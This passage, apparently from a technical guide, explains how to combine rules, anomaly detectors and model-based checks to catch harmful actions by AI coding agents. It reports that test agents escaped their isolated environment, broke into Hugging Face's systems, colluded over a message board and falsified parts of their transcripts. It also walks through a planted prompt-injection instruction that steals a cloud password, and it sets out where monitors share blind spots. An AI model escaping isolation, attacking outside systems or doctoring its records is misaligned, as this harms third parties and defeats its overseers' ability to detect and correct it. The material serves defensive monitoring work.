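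Fine-grained rules can make distinctions that network or file restrictions can't, such as between messaging a colleague and posting in public. But adding a rule that blocks actions or requires approval can never reduce the number of interruptions. If the new rule falsely matches 0.5% of harmless actions that no other rule stops, it adds an average of one interruption to a session with 200 such actions. That may be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a production database, but not to enforce a preference about commit messages.

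People may also write fine-grained rules poorly. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies that the participants wrote stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A security team might do better, but the result is a reason not to expect every developer to write a personal policy.

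Personal rules also tend to become too permissive. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions cover anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions while it is active.

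Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. A rule in ordinary language can keep working when the tools change, as Beno's test without command names suggests, but it may depend on facts about the project. If a team moves its production database and nobody updates the description, a rule about production data may protect only the old server.

The security team rarely knows such facts, and a project's developers may lack the time or expertise to judge every risk. It would be sensible for the security team to maintain the few strict rules and for each project to keep a short list of its own repositories, production systems and approved services. The people who change those systems could then update the list as part of the same work. Someone should also keep a small set of harmless and harmful tool calls to retest the rules that a model applies.

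Organisations can leave part of this work to the vendor, although only they can say which of their servers matter. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer relies on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. Any change to the vendor's default rules, good or bad, reaches every customer at once.

None of these studies followed a set of rules through months of changes to a project, so it is unknown how much work it takes to maintain many fine-grained rules. The interruptions that rules cause are much better documented. Both the interruptions and the unknown maintenance work are reasons to start with a few strict rules and add a finer one only for a specific harm that the existing rules would miss.

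## Combining the three kinds of detection

A script that reads a cloud password and then contacts an unfamiliar server may be stealing the password or publishing a new version of the team's software. Two invented sessions show which methods can distinguish these cases.

In the first session, a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The project's notes contain a planted instruction to run a setup script, which sends the developer's cloud password to an outsider. In the other session, a developer asks the agent to publish the software on a hosting service that the team joined yesterday. The team's release guide names a script that uses the cloud password to log in and upload the software.

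Suppose every method receives both tool calls and system calls. One signature rule matches a credential read followed by a connection to an unfamiliar address. The anomaly detector's baseline comes from the team's earlier sessions. The policy allows project scripts to run, but only the release script may read the cloud password, and agents may contact only listed hosts. The tables give each method's likely verdict on each step, assuming nothing stopped the session earlier.

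Fixing the test, with a planted instruction:

| Step | Signature rules | Learned baseline | Check against the request | Policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the failing test | Pass: no known pattern | Pass: a usual first step | Pass: the task needs it | Pass: agents may run tests |
| 2. Read the project's notes | Pass: the planted text has new wording | Pass: agents often read notes | Pass: the notes may help | Pass: agents may read project files |
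| 3. Start the setup script | Pass: an ordinary command | Weak alert: a new script | Unsure: some tests need a setup | Pass: agents may run project scripts |
| 4. The script reads the cloud password | Pass: the sequence is incomplete | Alert: test repairs rarely touch this file | Alert: the test needs no cloud password | Block: this script has no permission |
| 5. The script contacts a new host | Alert: the sequence is complete | Alert: an unfamiliar host | Alert: the task needs no upload | Block: the host is not on the list |
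| 6. Run the test again | Pass: no known pattern | Pass: a usual last step | Pass: the task needs it | Pass: agents may run tests |

Publishing the software:

| Step | Signature rules | Learned baseline | Check against the request | Policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the software | Pass: no known pattern | Pass: a common step | Pass: a release needs it | Pass: agents may build |
| 2. Read the release guide | Pass: no known pattern | Pass: agents often read guides | Pass: it describes the task | Pass: agents may read project files |
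| 3. Start the release script | Pass: an ordinary command | Weak alert: few earlier releases | Pass: this is the task | Pass: agents may run project scripts |
| 4. The script reads the cloud password | Pass: the sequence is incomplete | Alert: few sessions touch this file | Pass: publishing needs a login | Pass: this script has permission |
| 5. The script contacts a new host | Alert: the sequence is complete | Alert: an unfamiliar host | Pass: the developer named the service | Block: the host is not on the list |
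| 6. Save the new version number | Pass: no known pattern | Pass: a common step | Pass: part of a release | Pass: agents may edit project files |

The signature rules and the baseline give almost the same results for the release and the theft because the two scripts do almost the same things. At step 5 of the release, every check except the one against the request flags the action, so a majority vote would stop legitimate work. The policy would also allow the release if the team had remembered to add the new host to the list.

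In the theft, the policy acts before the script has anything to send, while the signature rule can't match until the connection at step 5. Agents may read source code, so if the script had stolen that instead, the policy could have caught it only through its list of hosts.

### Either detector or both

The simplest ways to combine two detectors are to alert when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose detector A catches 60% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless sessions, while detector B catches 50% and flags 1%. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that A is as likely to catch the attacks B misses as the ones B catches, and likewise for false alarms. Then:

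recall if either may alert = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

recall if both must alert = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The same formulas give the false-positive rates. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, 10 of them hostile, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.02 | 6 | about 2,000 | 0.3% |
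| B alone | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Either | 0.8 | about 0.03 | 8 | about 2,980 | 0.3% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 3 | about 20 | 13% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before raising an alert makes the workload manageable but misses seven out of ten attacks. Raising an alert when either one fires catches eight out of ten but produces almost 3,000 false alerts.

These figures can be badly wrong if the detectors aren't independent. If A also catches every attack that B catches, adding B leaves recall at 0.6. If B is good at catching the attacks A misses, the two together could catch nearly every attack.

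False alarms can overlap as well. If A also flags every harmless session that B flags, requiring both to flag a session leaves a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 1,000 false alerts instead of 20. The software release is one such session, since the same two events set off both the signature rule and the baseline.

### A test of independence

King and colleagues published the figures needed to check independence for two real detectors. One is Cisco's MCP scanner, which reads only tool lists, and the other is the trained Llama 3.1 8B, which here reads only kernel evidence. Their verdicts on 731 attacks through tampered MCP servers were:

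| | Llama catches | Llama misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner catches | 115 | 1 |
| Scanner misses | 602 | 13 |

The scanner missed 615 attacks and Llama missed 14. If their misses were independent, about 12 attacks (615 × 14 / 731) would get past both. In fact 13 did, so these figures give no reason to reject independence.

Even so, Llama caught 717 attacks alone, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, and adding the scanner raises the total only to 718. The scanner also flags 16.3% of the sessions without an effective attack, so accepting an alert from either would raise the false alarms from about 30 to at least 186 in 1,140 such sessions. Lowering Llama's own threshold would work much better, catching nine more attacks with about 26 more false alarms, although King and colleagues chose that threshold on the same sessions they tested.

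A second detector has to be good at finding attacks as well as independent of the first. The scanner was independent of Llama, which makes the formula valid, but the scanner did no better than chance at picking out effective attacks.

The pattern is similar for the other detectors that King and colleagues paired with the scanner:

| Detector | Attacks caught alone | Added by the scanner | Missed by both | Predicted if independent |
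|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 674 | 8 | 49 | 48 |
| TabPFN | 670 | 10 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen3-80B | 535 | 41 | 155 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 717 | 1 | 13 | 12 |

The scanner helped Qwen the most, mainly because Qwen alone missed the most attacks. The scanner might help the trained detectors more on unfamiliar attacks, since they had trained on attacks similar to those in this test. But 2,068 of ACE's 4,047 sessions had no MCP server, so the scanner had nothing to read in them, and combining it with another detector would be no better than using that detector alone.

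### Shared blind spots

Detectors are most likely to fail together when they use the same incomplete record. If the methods in the theft example received only tool calls, they would miss steps 4 and 5, which happen inside the script. The signature rule could not match its full sequence, and the policy would permit the script. The other two methods would produce only a weak alert and some uncertainty at step 3.

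Suppose 30% of attacks leave no trace in the tool calls, and detectors A and B read only tool calls. If their overall recalls are 0.6 and 0.5, A catches about 86% of the visible attacks and B about 71%. If their misses on visible attacks are independent, both detectors miss only 4% of those attacks. Together they then catch 67% of all attacks, compared with the 80% predicted by assuming independence across all attacks.

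A third or fourth detector on the same record could raise recall from 67% to 70% at most. A detector that read system calls and caught half of the attacks that don't appear in that record would add 15 percentage points. A team with two detectors on tool calls will therefore often gain more from adding a new source of evidence than from adding a third method.

The ten ACE detectors had this problem with secrets copied into a log, and so did the ten models in Beno's test whose recall dropped to the same level on shortened actions. A vote among several of those models would have helped very little.

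### Programs that behave alike

Full system records don't help if they don't capture the difference between harmless and harmful actions. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with matched pairs of programs. They were looking for agents that an organisation has not approved rather than for malicious actions, but the logic applies to both.

Three of Canale and Soulis's synthetic agents kept a connection to a language-model service open and passed harmless commands to a shell. Each had a twin that ran the same script with the same timing but connected to something else, such as a public index of software packages. The researchers applied two behavioural rules. One flagged any program in a language such as Python that held an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other applied the same test to every program. Both rules flagged all three agents and all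 three twins.

If the agent and its twin look identical in every behaviour a detector can observe, a detector that relies only on that behaviour must give both the same verdict. However it is tuned, it will either miss the agent or flag the twin. Real programs are rarely exact twins, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, and a detector that used finer details of timing might separate some of them.

Canale and Soulis's own detector also identifies the remote service by looking it up in a catalogue. It flags a program that both connects to a known language-model service and runs a shell. This rule separated all three agents from their twins. On the full test, the detector caught all 12 agents in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs, while the behaviour rules each flagged four of the nine. The test was small and ran on one computer, and Canale and Soulis had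 corrected their detector after seeing its mistakes on some of these cases.

Detection by identity can also fail. The detector missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediate server that wasn't in the catalogue, while both behaviour rules flagged the agent. The policy in the release example makes the opposite error and blocks a legitimate host that nobody has listed yet.

Another experiment by Canale and Soulis shows that requiring two signals at once can cause missed detections. They scanned an agent that connected to its model only intermittently and used a new short-lived shell for each call. In 40 scans at random moments, their detector reported the connection 15 times but found the connection and a shell together only 4 times. A monitor that requires both signals should therefore remember each one for a while instead of waiting for them to coincide.

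### Elastic's tunnel case

The Mac that Elastic investigated in July 2026 produced plenty of signals, but they left its analysts with the same kind of ambiguity. The alerts had started three days before the Claude Code session that used the tunnels:

| Date in July | Activity | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tunnel and private-network programs appeared on the Mac | Malicious file |
| 21 | A script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service | Suspicious Python script using the network |
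| 22 | The number of alerts about programs started by AI tools jumped | Program started by an AI tool or MCP server |
| 23 | Shells under the agent sent a password to a tunnel address | Connection to a suspicious type of domain |
| 23 | The session opened another tunnel to a program on the Mac | Connection to a suspicious web service |
| 23 | The session installed background tasks to keep the access working | Lasting change made by an AI tool |
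| 23 | The session searched for related programs that were running | Search for running programs |

Some details looked hostile. The session had run with permission prompts turned off, and a script tried the login page repeatedly until it responded, much as malware checks in with its operator. The script's status messages were in Russian, although the word Elastic quotes just means "check". Other details fitted a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere. The names of the background tasks suggested they were meant to keep a local dashboard running.

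A developer setting up remote access could have set off all seven kinds of alert, so together they may not be much stronger evidence of malice than one alone. The rules recorded what the programs did, which was the same whether or not the tunnel was malicious. To settle the matter, someone had to find out whether the developer had asked for the tunnel, which could be checked in the conversation, and whether the organisation allowed it. A policy against unapproved tunnels would settle the second question and justify closing the tunnel before anyone had worked out the motive.

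Elastic has a rule that records every program an AI tool starts, and it treats these records as context until something more serious appears. If the evidence supports two interpretations, Elastic recommends writing down both.

### Signals and responses in the Hugging Face incident

Someone also has to act on a correct alert. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates, where "the package server" is the internal service from which the agents were supposed to download software.

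| Date | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board on the package server, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan for open network services | Responders traced it to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
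| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the server offline and revoked their credentials. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had taken place from 11 to 13 July | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the effect on OpenAI's own data |
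| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, informed Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

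The agents' written reasoning was another signal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had written that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI already monitored reasoning automatically, but mainly when its staff used coding agents, not in research runs like these. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

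Only OpenAI makes that claim, and it does so in hindsight. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so it cannot confirm the dates in the table either. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Independent records from the operating system or network would make such falsification easier to detect.

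Hugging Face first detected the attack through AI-assisted anomaly detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model separated important signals from routine activity, and that correlating those signals revealed the break-in. The break-in started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

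### Which layer blocks and which one alerts

A team could let any detector block an action, but then every method's false alarms would interrupt work. Requiring all the detectors to agree would avoid most interruptions and miss any attack that even one of them missed. A more practical arrangement gives each method a response that matches how certain it is:

| Evidence | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
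| A precise match or a firm policy | Block before the action | A script without permission tries to read the cloud password |
| Weaker signs | Add to the session's score, and alert above a threshold | An unfamiliar host, or a file that agents rarely open |
| No sign at all | Isolation limits the damage | The test runs where there is no cloud password to steal |

Blocking rules come first because they need few resources and can prevent harm. They should apply to trusted agents too, as Elastic argues in its post on the Hugging Face break-in.

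A detection system can combine weaker signals by updating the odds that a session is hostile. An alert multiplies those odds by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For detector A this is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, and for detector B it is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. With 10 hostile sessions in 100,000, the odds start at about 1 to 10,000. After an alert from A, they are 30 to 10,000, a probability of 0.3%. If B also raises an alert, the probability rises to 13%. A further independent signal that is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions would raise it to 60%, which is probably high enough for an analyst to review the session.

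Combining signals works only if each one adds new information. If a signature rule and the anomaly baseline both flag the same password file, the team should count that evidence once. Signals also need to expire, or a long harmless session will eventually collect enough of them to raise an alert.

A language model can review the sessions that score highly, using the request to tell a theft from a release. If it checks only 10 of the 100 tool calls in the earlier example, the delay falls from over three minutes to 20 seconds. However, the model never receives attacks that the other checks miss. If those checks forward 95% of attacks and the model recognises 90% of what it receives, overall recall is about 86%.

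Isolation protects against attacks that nobody recognises, but it can fail too. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server, a service they were supposed to use. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

A team also needs to decide what to do while an alert is unresolved. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. In the example with detectors A and B, it would cause about 20 needless pauses per 100,000 sessions if both detectors had to fire, but almost 3,000 if either could trigger a pause.

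### The cost of another layer

Adding layers produces more alerts and requires more upkeep. If five independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless sessions and any of them can raise an alert, 4.9% of harmless sessions will produce one. Each layer also needs maintenance when the project changes. When the team in the release example starts using a new hosting service, someone has to add the host to the policy and perhaps write an exception to the signature rule.

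Some layers don't need to send alerts to a person. An unfamiliar host can raise a session's score without interrupting anyone, and isolation can limit damage without raising alerts. A team can also test a proposed detector on recorded sessions by counting the additional attacks it catches. It should compare that count with how many more attacks the existing detector would catch if allowed the same number of extra false alarms. Cisco's scanner would fail this comparison if it were added alongside Llama.

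The objection about upkeep is harder to answer, because someone still has to maintain the scores, exceptions and lists even if nobody sees the individual alerts. A small team may be better off with isolation, a short list of approved hosts and a few precise blocking rules than with a learned baseline that nobody has time to update. Another layer makes sense when the team can name an attack that the current layers would miss, has a record that would show it, and has someone available to respond.
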